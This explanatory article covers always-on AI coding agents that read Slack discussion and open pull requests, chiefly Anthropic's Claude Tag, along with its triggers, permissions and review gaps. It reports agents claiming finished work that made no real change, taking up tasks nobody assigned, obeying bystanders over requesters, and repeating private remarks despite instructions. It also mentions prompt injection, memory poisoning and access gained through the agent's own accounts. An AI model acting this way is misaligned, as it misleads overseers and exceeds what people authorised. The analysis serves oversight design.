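# Long-running AI agents that follow workplace discussions and change a code repository

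## How an agent turns workplace discussion into code changes

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and edits code in a loop until the task is done. For most of their short history, a person opened one of these agents, typed a task and waited. By 2026, companies were adding them to software teams' chat channels, often on Slack, a workplace messaging service. An agent there can read a conversation about a broken feature, conclude that the code needs a fix and write one, sometimes before anyone has asked. Software teams have had decades to work out how to check code, but little reason to check the conversation that led to it, because a person used to read that conversation and decide what to change.

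### The path of a code change

A *repository* is the shared store of a project's code and its history of changes. The history records what changed, when, and under whose account, so a team can find and undo the change that introduced a fault.

A *branch* is a separate line of work inside the repository. Edits on a branch don't change the main version, so a person or an agent can make mistakes there with little harm.

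A *pull request* is a proposal to merge a branch's changes into the main version. It shows the altered lines beside the old ones, and colleagues can comment, ask for revisions or approve. A *draft* pull request is marked as not ready to merge.

*Continuous integration* (CI) automatically builds and tests each proposed change. It catches faults that the tests cover, but it doesn't check whether anyone wanted the change.

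*Merging* a proposal adds it to the main version of the code. Many teams configure the repository to block merging until CI passes and someone other than the author approves.

*Deployment* puts the merged code into service. Some teams deploy by hand on a chosen day. Others deploy every merge automatically, so the merge is the last point at which a person can stop a change before it reaches users.

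### The five parts of an always-on agent

An always-on agent keeps state between periods of work and can start work without a person's request. It seems always on to the user, but it is asleep most of the time, as Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains. An event wakes it for one stretch of work, called a *run*, and it saves what happened before going back to sleep. The run takes place within a *session*, the transcript of messages and tool calls. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an agent as always-on if stored information from earlier sessions can shape or authorise its next action, whether or not the program ever runs continuously.

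Anthropic names five parts that surround the model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Suppose a team's nightly data export has started failing and two people mention it in the channel within the same second.

An **event inbox** is a durable list, usually a database table, between the sources and the agent. A small program called a handler writes every incoming event to the list, and a worker reads from it and starts the agent's runs. Without an inbox, each message calls the agent directly, so two messages can start competing runs, which may produce two branches that edit the same file in different ways. Messages can also be lost unnoticed if the agent's server crashes. The inbox records the status of each event, so work survives a crash and the system can discard duplicate copies of an event. If two colleagues report the same fault in different words, the inbox treats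 the reports as distinct events, so the agent has to judge whether they describe the same fault.

**Timers** wake the agent when nothing has happened. There are at least two designs. In the scheduled deployments of Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, each firing starts a new session, so the agent has only its instructions and stored memory. In *Right on Schedule*, from coding-agent maker Amp, the agent wakes with its saved prompt and full history, and it can set the schedule itself. One of Amp's examples is a request to merge a change and send a reminder two days later to clean up a temporary switch in the code, though much may have changed in the channel by then.

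**Memory** carries information from one run to the next. The transcript alone is a weak form of memory, but it is useful for recovery. Anthropic's engineers keep the session log outside the program that drives the model, so that if the program crashes, a replacement can resume from the last event. Memory proper is what the agent retains and looks up later, such as a project's conventions or a promise to a colleague. Ding and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. A summary written months ago can outweigh fresh evidence because the search for relevant memories ranks it higher, and a false entry planted in an ordinary conversation can take effect long after the conversation ends. Checking the current prompt fixes neither problem. Researchers have worked more on the easier part of the problem, which is how stored information changes. Of the 435 works, 160 deal with such changes, 72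 deal with who authorised the information to influence an action, and 27 offer any way to roll the information back.

**Permissions** determine what the agent can read and change. An agent may borrow the rights of whoever asks, or it may have a *service account*, which belongs to the agent rather than a person. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent at a large technology company that had a service account in the chats, documents and code repositories of over 20 teams. A team could give it the same access as a human colleague. A stored credential can keep granting access after the person who supplied it meant it to lapse. In an earlier design at Anthropic, code that the model generated ran in the same container as the credentials, so any harmful code the agent wrote could reach them.

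The **outbox** is the route by which work reaches people and other systems, such as through a reply in the thread, an email or a pull request. Its typical failure is duplication. For example, the agent opens a pull request, the worker crashes before recording it, and the replacement worker opens another. An engineer's blog, tianpan.co (2026), recommends that the worker take a lock, check whether the job is already done, and record completion before releasing the lock, with the record and the result saved in one database transaction. This works when the result is stored in the same database, but a pull request is stored on an outside server. For that case, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a method in which the worker first stores its intended action under a fixed identifier and uses the same identifier for any retry. The outside service must then return the earlier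 result or end up in the same state. If it does neither, the system has to force an explicit reconciliation.

### Headlong: an agent that does not wait

Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026), a joint project with MIT, runs an agent continuously instead of letting it sleep. Headlong is open-source software of under 10,000 lines, built around a loop that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next thought, given its past thoughts. A thought can remain part of the monologue or trigger a command. Messages from people enter this single stream as observations rather than opening new sessions, and the agent decides whether and when to answer.

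The institute's staff shared one such agent, Audel, over Slack and other apps for several weeks. Without being asked, Audel reviewed two teammates' unfinished branches and found a model name written directly into the code. On its first day, it also sent a colleague an unrequested audit of eight stale branches and corrected its count ten minutes later. Because all its conversations share a single stream, Audel often repeated to one person what another had told it, although the staff had instructed it not to. They have not studied what it does when two people give it conflicting instructions. They describe the software as alpha research code and advise running it with a spending cap in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment.

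The two designs are mechanically more alike than they sound, because Headlong's continuous thinking is a chain of short runs, each of which ends by scheduling the next. In Anthropic's design, a new run starts only when something arrives in the inbox, whereas in Headlong the previous thought is enough to start one. Nobody could therefore list in advance every occasion on which Headlong's agent might act on a repository.

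### Four ways work starts

The simplest way to start the agent is a **mention**, in which someone types the agent's name and a request. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an agent that anyone in a Slack channel can give a task. A mention records who made the request and when, but that person may have no authority over the code.

An agent can run on a **schedule**, so that nobody has to make a new request each time. Anthropic's *Set up routines* gives the example of an agent that reads a channel's open threads at nine every weekday, checks the linked tickets and pull requests, and posts a line about each thread.

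An **event in another system** can also wake the agent, such as a CI run finishing, a reviewer leaving comments, or a monitoring service raising an alarm. A person chose the trigger in advance, but whoever causes the event supplies the text the agent reads. That may be a stranger attempting *prompt injection*, which means planting text for the agent to treat as an instruction.

An agent can also start work on its **own judgement**, without a mention, schedule or assigned task. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied could file a bug report because a chat discussion seemed to describe a bug. They count Claude Tag among the commercial agents built to be proactive in this way.

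These categories overlap. When an Amp agent sets its own timer, a schedule wakes it, but the agent may have chosen to do the work. A person who asks an agent to check a dashboard every two hours and investigate anything new has approved the checking but left the agent to select the problems. Oversight requires knowing who chose a particular piece of work, and the log entry for what woke the process may not include that information.

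### From a message to deployed code

The work passes through roughly the same stages whatever starts it. A person can be involved at any stage, but few teams will want someone involved at every stage.

| Stage | What happens | Where a person can stand |
|---|---|---|
| Collect messages | The agent reads the thread and linked files or tickets | Choose the channels it can read; exclude particular messages |
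| Decide whether work is needed | The agent separates a request from mere talk | Confirm the proposed task before anything else happens |
| Plan | The agent picks the files to change and a test of success | Read and correct the plan |
| Edit and test | The agent changes a branch inside a sandbox | Watch the session, redirect it or stop it |
| Open a pull request | The agent publishes the change with a description | Insist on a draft, with links to the messages behind it |
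| Review | CI runs; reviewers comment; the agent revises | Approve the change or reject it |
| Merge | The change enters the main version | Perform the merge, or set the rules that block it |
| Deploy | Users receive the new version | Release to a few users first; reverse the release |

Team members in Qadri and colleagues' study could add the tag #NoAgent to a message they wanted the agent to leave alone. This tag acts at the first stage of the process, while most established controls apply around review and merge and vary in strength. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the rejected action, from a gate, which connects the decision to a mechanism that can block the action. An agent that posts a plan and continues without waiting has offered only an advisory review.

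Even a strict check before merging comes too late to stop an agent from starting work it shouldn't have. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) measured the decision to start a task separately from the work that follows. At Microsoft, they built a simulated company with mail, chat, calendars, files and business records, and hid 120 tasks in the workspaces of 44 employees. Their agent first read a workspace in two sessions without write access, one to learn what the employee works on and one to list the tasks the employee owed and the records supporting each task. A new session with write access then carried out each correctly identified task. They ran the agent three times with each of 17 models.

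Across all runs, the agent listed 1,663 tasks that the employee it was working for did not need to do. In 60% of these it reopened a request that someone had already answered, in 28% it took up a request addressed to a colleague, and in the rest it turned background material into a task. It rarely invented evidence, as 99.6% of the records it cited existed, but it misjudged what those messages called for. Of the 4,943 real tasks it found and attempted, it fully completed about half, and in 5% it reported the work done without having made any change that counted. The precision of a model's task list correlated only weakly with the quality of its execution (0.27).

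The scores, which range from 0.23 to 0.70, overstate the agents' performance in one respect, because the experiment never acted on the false alarms. Grok 4.7 reopened 68 closed items per run and still came fourth overall because it was not penalized for the unnecessary work. In a repository, each of those items could become a branch and a pull request that somebody has to read. Few of the tasks involved code, so the percentages may not carry over to programming. Separating read-only discovery from writing does carry over, and it gives a person a natural point to review the list.

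### Why a chat channel is not a ticket

Software teams traditionally turn discussion into a written record before changing code. A *ticket* describes one problem or request in a tracking system, with an owner, a status and usually a definition of what counts as finished. *OfficeTown* (2026), a simulated office staffed by AI agents, requires each request to identify the intended outcome, the responsible person, the relevant materials and the deadline. Meeting notes can summarise a discussion, but approving something or marking it complete takes a separate, explicit action.

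Chat has no rule for marking which suggestions a team has adopted. Suppose someone writes that the export is broken again, probably because of the new compression library, and someone else jokingly proposes deleting the feature. A third person disagrees about the library, and an hour later the first admits that the fault was on their own laptop. A fourth says the time limit is too short anyway. That last remark may be worth acting on, but nobody has said whether the team agrees. Developers in *Beyond Agile* (2017) reported using Slack for teamwork and deployment notices, but also for news, memes and games. Teams don't reliably agree on conventions either. *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020) found that the people it studied had often adopted Slack without discussing how to use it, which left some frustrated and confused. They also worried about discussions of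 one issue spreading across several tools. An agent that reads only the channel may miss a decision made elsewhere.

Chat is still useful for an agent to read because developers explain their decisions there, including reasons that a terse ticket often omits. *Rationale in Development Chat Messages* (2017) treats chat messages as a source of these reasons, though a person or a tool has to extract them from the rest of the conversation.

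Retractions are hard to handle because whether they count depends on who makes them. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scripted channels in which an assistant promises one person to do something once a condition holds, such as deploying a service after the tests pass, and a later message cancels the request. In these tests, only the requester, someone the requester named, or someone authorised by the operator's written policy could release the assistant from its promise. With no policy in place, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the task in 89% of runs after an uninvolved peer told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. GPT-6.1 Sol also dropped 17% of tasks that nobody had cancelled, so the peer's message does not explain all of its 83%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B often failed to stop when it should have, going ahead in 69% of runs after the requester had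 cancelled. Typically it acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later. When the requester cancelled and a bystander then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the bystander in at least 67% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise raised GPT-6.1 Sol's strict accuracy from 50% to 81%. The policy was not enough for models that lose track of cancellations, which also needed a record of their promises. GPT-6 Luna carried out promises it had been released from more often with the policy than without it. When the agent also kept a ledger that listed each promise's owner and current status, much as a ticket would, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy was 83%, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

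*Unreviewed discussion* is workplace talk that nobody with authority has turned into an approved task, though plenty of it is accurate and sensible. Mentioning an agent in a thread does not automatically approve what the thread says. If an engineer with authority over the export code tags an agent under a forty-message thread and writes "please fix this", the engineer has approved a fix, but the guesses and half-decisions in the other messages are still unreviewed. The agent will use those messages to work out what "this" is. When an agent starts work without being asked, nobody has approved even a fix. Unless the team adds an earlier check, the first person to judge whether the work should have been done at all is the reviewer of the finished pull request.

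## Claude Tag: how it decides to start work without being asked

Anthropic released Claude Tag on 23 June 2026 for companies on its Team and Enterprise plans, and it was still in public beta in December. The company's Claude model joins a Slack channel when someone adds it. Claude then reads the channel's history and suggests a few tasks it could take on. After that, it can start work even when nobody has mentioned it.

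At launch, Anthropic said that if a team enabled "ambient" behaviour, Claude would pass on relevant news from other channels and follow up on threads that had gone quiet. The July version of Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* covers more, and sorts messages by where people write them. Claude always answers a direct message. In a thread it has already joined, it receives every reply, even if nobody mentions it again. At the top level of a channel, it replies "sometimes", when it can answer a question or pick up a task. Deciding whether to reply is hard there because people are mostly talking to each other.

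### From one message at a time to the whole channel

Until August, a small classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, decided whether Claude Tag should start work without being asked. It assessed each new message alone and gave a yes or a no. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), which announced the replacement, illustrates the weakness of this approach with two engineers, Priya and Devon, who are investigating the same bug from different starting points. Priya posts a theory about the cause, and Devon posts evidence that bears on it. Neither has time to check the theory, and neither asks for help. Neither message alone calls for action, so the classifier correctly does nothing each time, and the bug remains unfixed.

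A more accurate classifier of the same kind wouldn't have solved this, because anything that classifies each message on its own must treat Devon's evidence the same way whether or not Priya has posted her theory. It could catch this case only by flagging every post like Devon's, including those that need no response. It could just as easily make the opposite mistake and flag "The export is broken again" when a colleague had written five minutes earlier that she was already fixing it.

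In August Anthropic removed the classifier. Claude itself now reads messages from across the channel, along with its memory and any standing instructions, and makes one of four moves:

- It replies inline if the answer is short, verifiable and new to the channel.
- It starts deeper work in a thread if a message deserves real time.
- It routes the message to work already in progress if the message adds to that work.
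- It says nothing.

Claude sees Priya's and Devon's messages, starts an investigation in a thread, and brings both engineers into it, all within two minutes.

Nobody decided that this bug deserved an investigation. It probably did, and an investigation that only reads logs and code does little harm if it turns out to be pointless. Anthropic's example stops before any code changes. The lack of a human decision matters more when "deeper work" includes writing a fix, which it can if the channel has access to the repository.

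Routing a message to an existing session can also create ambiguity. Suppose an engineer has asked Claude to repair the export, and someone else remarks at the top level that the export's time limit is too short. Claude may pass this to the session doing the repair, which then has to judge whether the remark is background or an extra request. Anthropic doesn't describe how the session decides.

Researchers had already built both designs, and *DiscussLLM* (2025) compares them. In one, a classifier decides when to speak and then triggers a separate model to write the contribution. In the other, a single language model reads the conversation and produces either a contribution or a marker for silence. The classifier system is faster. Reading the whole channel takes more computation, and Anthropic acknowledges that the change increases Claude Tag's usage, although it doesn't count the additional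 context toward customers' spending limits.

### From a message to a draft pull request

Anthropic runs two kinds of session in a channel. The channel session reads top-level messages and answers mentions there. When a task needs investigation or tools, the channel session opens a thread under the message and starts a dedicated thread session with its own sandbox.

Suppose Claude finds the cause of Priya and Devon's bug and starts to fix it. It clones the repository into the sandbox, edits the files, runs code to test the changes, and pushes them to GitHub as a branch or a pull request. Usually it opens a draft pull request under the Claude GitHub App's name and posts the link in the thread. A few minutes after the session finishes its turn, the system discards the sandbox. The thread and the session's transcript remain, so a reply the next day resumes the same session in a fresh sandbox.

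For a longer task, Claude posts a checklist and ticks off items by editing its own message. Slack doesn't send notifications for edits, so the thread can look inactive while Claude is still working. This is a small nuisance for someone who asked for the work and knows to check the thread. But when nobody asked, Claude's first message may be the only notice the team gets before the finished result, so anyone who objects has to see it in time to press the Stop button.

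When Claude starts work unprompted, nobody has defined what counts as done, so it also has to decide that itself. Anthropic's guide advises engineers to include a definition in every bug-fix request, for example that CI passes and the pull request links back to the thread, so that the session can check its work against it. The guide also suggests asking for only a diagnosis when the team wants to decide on the fix itself, to keep the session from making "code changes nobody asked for". A team could apply that advice to unprompted work with a standing instruction to investigate freely and edit code only on request.

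Another problem is that the session may not have read the whole thread. If someone mentions Claude partway into an existing thread, Anthropic gives the session a window of the thread's messages and filters out replies from other bots. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) includes an example of the effect. Hema Thanki, a product marketer, asked Claude to turn a thread of more than 15 messages, in which colleagues disagreed about what was needed, into a document for customers. She later noticed that the truncated thread had skewed the framing, pasted in the fuller context, and went through four versions in all. She could correct the framing because she knew what was missing, which a reviewer who opens a pull request without having followed the thread would not know.

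Deleting a message doesn't withdraw it either. Claude isn't notified when someone deletes a reply, and it keeps the version it has already read. To retract a mistaken bug report, an engineer has to post a new reply saying it was wrong.

Anthropic's *Carvana turns Slack alerts into production fixes with Claude Tag*, a customer story about an online car retailer, describes one of the few published examples of a code change that nobody requested. Carvana's customer verification team connected Claude Tag to the channel where its software releases and errors appear. One weekend, the logs didn't contain enough information to explain a strange deployment, so Claude opened a pull request to add better logging. That was a sensible response to missing information, and a change that only adds logging is usually easy to review. Anthropic doesn't report whether the team merged it.

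In the channel used by Carvana's retail science team, Claude investigates each alert and posts its analysis, and then an engineer asks for the pull request in the same thread. This lets a person decide whether Claude should go on to edit the code, and it takes only one extra message. Anthropic reports that alerts in the channel fell by 56% as the team fixed recurring causes. Anthropic is the vendor describing a satisfied customer, and its account doesn't include the number of investigations that found nothing useful.

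### Routines

Teams can also give Claude ongoing tasks, which Anthropic calls routines. A routine can run on a schedule, watch named channels for a topic, or subscribe to events in a repository. For instance, Claude can follow a single pull request, post when CI finishes or a review arrives, and tag someone only if a check has failed.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code, Cat Wu, described a broader routine. A team can tell Claude Tag to monitor every bug report in a channel, open a pull request to fix each one, and tag the engineer who last touched that part of the code. Claude Tag then does this for as long as the channel exists. The team has authorised the bug fixes, but Claude still has to decide which messages report bugs and which complain about software that is working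 as intended.

For this kind of watch, Anthropic suggests prompting Claude to open a draft only for bugs it can reproduce, and otherwise to reply with a list of what it tried. This checks what people report against how the software behaves. It would probably filter out a report of a broken export caused by a fault on someone's laptop, but it wouldn't filter out one user's complaint about a deliberate design choice, since that behavior reproduces every time.

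Some routines propose a change and leave the decision to a person. Molly Villagra, a product counsel at Anthropic, has Claude check marketing material against shared instructions before the lawyers see it. Todorova describes a routine that reviews the lawyers' feedback every Friday and proposes an update to those instructions, which Villagra approves or rejects. The same arrangement would suit a bug channel, where Claude could post a weekly list of the fixes it thinks are worth making.

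Routines can also keep running after they are no longer needed. According to Anthropic, they continue after their creator leaves the company but stop if someone removes the creator from the channel. For example, a routine set up in June to watch for bugs may still be opening pull requests in December, long after the team has moved its bug reports elsewhere. Members can ask Claude to list a channel's routines, but they have to remember to do so.

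### When Claude stops reading, and how people quiet it

If Claude repeatedly decides it has nothing to add in a channel, it stops following the channel until someone mentions it. Anthropic says this happens after about 100 top-level messages without a post or reply from Claude, though the number may change.

This saves computation and probably spares people some interruptions, but the drawback is greatest in channels where work comes up rarely. Suppose each message independently has a 1 in 200 chance of requiring work, and Claude speaks only when one does. After each contribution, the chance that none of the next 100 messages requires work is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so more often than not Claude would be asleep when the next problem came up. A team that relies on Claude to notice rare faults is better off with a routine.

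Besides sleep, Claude can lose track of a conversation when it replaces the channel's session. It does this after about an hour without activity, and also once the session is about a day old and the channel has gone quiet. Claude can still consult the channel's history and saved notes in the new session, but what it was working on in the old one doesn't carry over. If Devon had posted his evidence two days after Priya's theory, Claude would have had to find the theory again before it could connect the two.

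Members can quiet Claude in several ways. In July they could tell Claude in a thread to respond only to mentions, save the same instruction for the whole channel, or remove Claude. The August release added a "Respond automatically" switch, which any member can turn off. By December, Anthropic offered an "Only when @-mentioned" channel setting and a !mute command for single threads. The thumbs-down button under a reply also mutes the thread, but a thumbs-down emoji reaction does not.

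Muting a thread doesn't affect routine posts or other threads, so a team that wants no unrequested code changes has to restrict Claude to mentions and also review its routines. A team can instead set partial limits in plain language, such as allowing Claude to join in only on discussions about the deployment pipeline.

### What "roughly 30% better" leaves open

Anthropic reports that the August version is "roughly 30% better" at deciding when to respond. The announcement doesn't include a baseline, a test set or the metric that improved, so the figure could mean, for example, 30% fewer errors or a 30% higher average score.

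Anthropic describes a rubric for grading Claude's choices, channel by channel. The principles it names are how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in the response, and whether a person is better suited to respond. These are reasonable criteria for a comment, but they omit the main question about a code change, which is whether the team wants it. A correct fix for a real fault that no engineer has time to address could do well on all three principles even if the team had agreed to leave the fault alone until the next release.

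*ProACT* (2026), a study of agents in group conversations, sets a stricter test in one respect. An agent should step in only when the conversation contains evidence that the collaboration has broken down, and should stay silent while the group is making progress or solving the problem itself. The study doesn't cover who may authorise work either, but its agents only post messages to the group.

False starts matter so much because most messages don't call for work. Even a low error rate can therefore produce more false starts than correct ones. In a hypothetical channel of 500 messages, 10 call for work. If Claude starts work on 90% of those 10 and mistakenly does so on 5% of the other 490, it makes 9 correct starts and about 25 false ones, so nearly three quarters of the work it starts is unneeded.

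Catching the tenth message as well would hardly help. The share of good starts depends almost entirely on the false-start rate:

| Share of the other 490 messages that set off work | Wrong starts | Right starts | Share of all starts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 25 | 9 | 27% |
| 3.5% (a 30% cut) | about 17 | 9 | 34% |
| 1% | about 5 | 9 | 65% |
| 0.2% | about 1 | 9 | 90% |

If "30% better" meant 30% fewer false starts, a team with these numbers would still get about two false starts for every correct one. Accuracy alone would also be a poor measure, because an agent that never did anything would score 98%, by being right on about 490 of the 500 messages, while the agent in the example would score 95%. To help a team decide whether to switch the feature on, an evaluation has to report false starts and missed work separately.

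It should also separate the kinds of action, because some mistakes do more harm than others. A pointless inline reply wastes a few seconds of each reader's time. A pointless investigation costs money, because Anthropic charges for channel work by usage, and someone has to review any pull request it produces. Anthropic says an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one. *When2Speak* (2026) makes a similar distinction in training, with rewards that weigh false interruptions and missed interventions differently. This research is far from coding agents, though. The interventions in its dataset are syntheses of the discussion, facts, corrections, pointers to sources and definitions, so a badly timed one can do no worse than interrupt.

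### Experiments on when an agent should step in

Among experiments from 2025 and 2026, *HALO* (2026) has the most instructive numbers. At a given checkpoint, an agent could hold back or intervene at one of three levels, and human annotators judged whether its choice was acceptable. *HALO* then compared pairs of models using the same checkpoints and annotators.

A similar increase in how often a model intervenes can accompany better judgement in one pair of models and worse judgement in another. Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27 percentage points more often than the smaller and older Qwen3.5-9B, and annotators accepted its choices 14 points more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but annotators accepted its choices 15 points less often. Accepted interventions made up 6 points more of Pro's decisions than of Flash's, while accepted decisions not to intervene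 made up 21 points less. The models in each pair could also differ in configuration and in the evidence they had retrieved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intervening more often.

*HALO* also found that correctly deciding not to intervene can take work. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran an average of 16.7 commands before holding back in cases where annotators agreed with that decision, compared with 14.7 before an accepted intervention. This supports Anthropic's decision to drop a classifier that used only one message. It also means that an agent may read a fair amount in a channel where it never posts.

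*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) is closer to Claude Tag's situation, because it replays conversations among several people and asks a model to choose the turn at which to contribute. Models struggled to pick a suitable moment and tended to speak early. To find out whether the task itself caused the difficulty, the researchers gave it to lay participants recruited online and scored their choices against the turns that people had marked as ideal and the span marked as acceptable. Speaking early is a minor fault in the experiment's conversations about travel plans, but in a software team it can mean starting a fix before the person who reported the bug has had time to withdraw the report.

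Some evidence favours keeping a separate trigger. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) tested assistants that watch a person's desktop and offer help. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, caught 98% of the moments that called for help, but an automated judge rejected 52% of its suggestions. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, adding a dedicated triggering and routing step cut the share of rejected suggestions from 62% to 43%, while the share of moments caught fell only from 99% to 97%. These models are old and far weaker than the ones behind Claude Tag, and weak models have more to gain from a separate trigger. Still, the result is a reason to want Anthropic's before-and-after figures.

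*GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) addresses the related problem of extracting decisions from developers' talk, using transcripts of five real project meetings. Its system uses several cooperating agents to draft a record of each architectural decision, meaning a choice about how the software is structured. Four senior architects and fifteen students evaluated the output. The system captured most of the decisions that the experts had identified, and it was more stable than a single prompt. With only five meetings, this is a feasibility study. The system also missed some decisions, and an agent that misses a decision may write code that contradicts it.

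An example from inside Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much a first pass can miss. According to Todorova, Steph Soderborg, who works on product strategy, asked Claude to read the channels where staff discuss incidents, support and feedback, and to list every product problem that enterprise customers had reported in the past week. Claude listed 37. When she asked it to check its work, it found 15 more, so the first list held at most 71% of the problems. Claude took roughly 50 minutes to make that list, and Soderborg estimated that the job would have taken her at least a week by hand, so the first pass may still have been well worth doing.

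No agent in these experiments starts work on code because of something it read in a team's chat. Chen and colleagues' simulated company, where agents had to find their own tasks, comes closer to measuring the decision to start such work.

### How much of Anthropic's code comes from Claude Tag

At launch, Anthropic said that its internal version of Claude Tag created 65% of the product team's code. The news site Quartz attributed a different claim to Wu, that the tool had taken on "reviewing and merging" 65% of the team's code changes. The difference matters because an agent that reviews and merges code does the checking that an agent that writes code leaves to someone else.

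Anthropic's wording is better supported. Quartz credits Reuters for a quotation from Wu, but the Reuters story, as it appears in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag in Slack with plans for wider rollout* (2026), includes the quotation without the 65% figure. In July, Wu told Willison that Claude Tag "lands 65% of our product PRs". Programmers use "land" to mean getting a pull request merged, and Quartz may have stretched a similar remark. Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar also described review as a separate process, in which an automated reviewer examines every pull request and designated owners must approve changes to the most critical code.

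Anthropic has published two different measures that both come to 65%, one a share of code and the other a share of pull requests, and hasn't explained how it counts either. Much of that work also involves plenty of human direction. Wu described asking Claude Tag for a first attempt at a feature, which designers then adjust and engineers finish. Neither measure separates requested work from unprompted work, so neither can be used to work out how often Claude's own decision to start led to a merged change.

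Wu's account of review makes that gap more worrying. For changes to the outer layers of Anthropic's products, automated review has increasingly replaced human review altogether. Over more than six months, the team dropped human review for particular files once the automated reviewer was catching every issue in them. Whenever a pull request caused an incident, the team added it to the reviewer's test set. This process is a careful way to find faults, but it would never teach the reviewer to reject a needless change that works properly, because such a change has no fault to catch and causes no incident. Wu didn't say whether changes that Claude starts unprompted are reviewed the same way. If they are, some could reach users without any person having decided that they should be made.

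## Claude Tag: whose permissions it uses and who can direct it

In a Slack channel, Claude Tag works through its own service accounts, whereas a coding agent on an engineer's laptop usually uses that engineer's access. One of Claude's accounts is the Claude GitHub App, which is listed as the author of its pull requests. An administrator sets up others for tools such as a data warehouse. Anthropic ties the accounts' access to the channel, so everyone there can direct Claude, and what it can do "never changes based on who asked".

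### Access that belongs to the channel

An administrator puts connections, repositories, permitted web addresses and instructions into a *bundle*, then applies it to all of Slack, to one workspace or to one channel. Channels inherit what their workspace has. If only the payments channel has the payments repository, Claude can fix that code when an engineer asks there, but not when the engineer asks in the general channel.

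Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two main reasons for Claude to have separate accounts. First, agents increasingly act when nobody is present, such as when a routine runs hours after its creator has logged off. Second, several people may direct one agent at once. If three engineers and a product manager are debugging together, there is no good way to choose whose permissions Claude should borrow. Separate accounts also keep personal credentials out of shared channels, and an administrator can end Claude's access everywhere by revoking one identity.

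The drawback is that people can use Claude to access things they can't access themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member without access to a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow that. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Claude Tag*, by the identity-security software vendor Oasis Security, says that a Slack invitation now grants access. In its example, an employee could have Claude read a service's source code, including any access keys left in it, without anyone checking the employee's own permissions.

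Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) highlights a warning in Anthropic's setup guide that most workspaces let anyone join a public channel without an invitation, so who can use the bundle depends on the joining policy. Slack's own GitHub integration avoids this problem by using each person's GitHub login. Tenable, which sells security products, also sees an advantage in Anthropic's design because people can't bring their own wider privileges into the channel. For example, a senior engineer who can change any repository can't carelessly have Claude change one that the channel can't access.

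For a junior member, the extra ability to read code is a more serious gain than the ability to prompt pull requests. Disclosing confidential code to them can't be undone, but a pull request is only a proposal if someone else has to approve it.

In June, Anthropic planned an optional check that would let Claude act only when both the channel and the person asking had permission. This would answer the objection directly, but Anthropic's December documentation still states that access doesn't depend on who asks. Anthropic has since added a different option that lets Claude, with a person's permission, use their own connectors for a task they request in a channel. This adds the requester's access to the channel's without restricting the access the channel already has.

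### Restricting who can ask and what Claude can reach

By default, anyone in a connected workspace can use Claude in its channels, with or without a Claude account. On the Team plan, an owner can limit this to people in the company's Claude organization. On the Enterprise plan, an owner can restrict it by role. Every built-in role includes permission to use Claude Tag, and a person with several roles keeps access if any of them allows it. Unless the owner creates narrower roles, the restriction therefore excludes only people without an account in the organization.

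Anthropic offers no way to list the people who may direct Claude in a particular channel. A team that wants only its four maintainers to direct Claude in a repository would do best to grant the repository to a private channel with only those four members.

Claude doesn't answer in channels that include Slack guests, such as contractors, unless an administrator changes the default. With the "Channel only" setting, Claude can use what an administrator attached directly to the channel, but nothing the channel inherits. Guests can then have Claude use those connectors and repositories, and can read and change the channel's notes. They can't approve a permission request or stop a session, so a contractor could start a code change and have to ask an employee to stop it. The same setting applies to channels shared with another company, where Claude never gets more than channel-only access.

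Claude has no access to a repository until an administrator grants it. According to Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access*, the administrator can list repositories individually or connect all of them. Pluto Security, which sells security software for AI tools, tested Claude Tag in July and found that when several bundles apply to a channel, Claude uses only the most local credential for a service but combines the repository grants. A company-wide bundle that connects every repository therefore opens all of them even to a channel that someone had limited to two.

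Owners can also cap spending for the whole organization and for each channel, but not for one person's use of Claude in channels. Pluto found a default cap of $1,000 per billing period. A cap limits the bill from a runaway task, but it may not prevent a harmful pull request, which may cost very little to produce.

### Keys that Claude uses but never holds

Anthropic keeps credentials out of the sandbox where Claude runs code. Suppose Claude needs an error report from a monitoring service:

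1. Code in the sandbox sends the request without a key.
2. A network checkpoint called Agent Proxy compares the destination with the administrator's rules.
3. If a rule matches, the proxy fetches the key from a separate store, attaches it and forwards the request.
4. The error report comes back to the sandbox, but the key does not.

The proxy blocks destinations by default. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* lists three ways to allow one: a connection's own rule, the bundle's list of domains, and the general network setting of the environment where the session runs. Any one of them can be enough, so a loose environment setting can allow destinations that the bundle's list leaves out. A new environment can reach a set of package registries and developer sites by default. Requests to GitHub go through a separate proxy, and web searches run on Anthropic's servers, outside these rules.

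Pluto Security tested the block by asking Claude to contact a server that no rule allowed. The proxy refused, and Anthropic's log recorded the refusal along with the Slack user and thread the request came from. Asking Claude to read and summarise a page on such a server failed in the same way.

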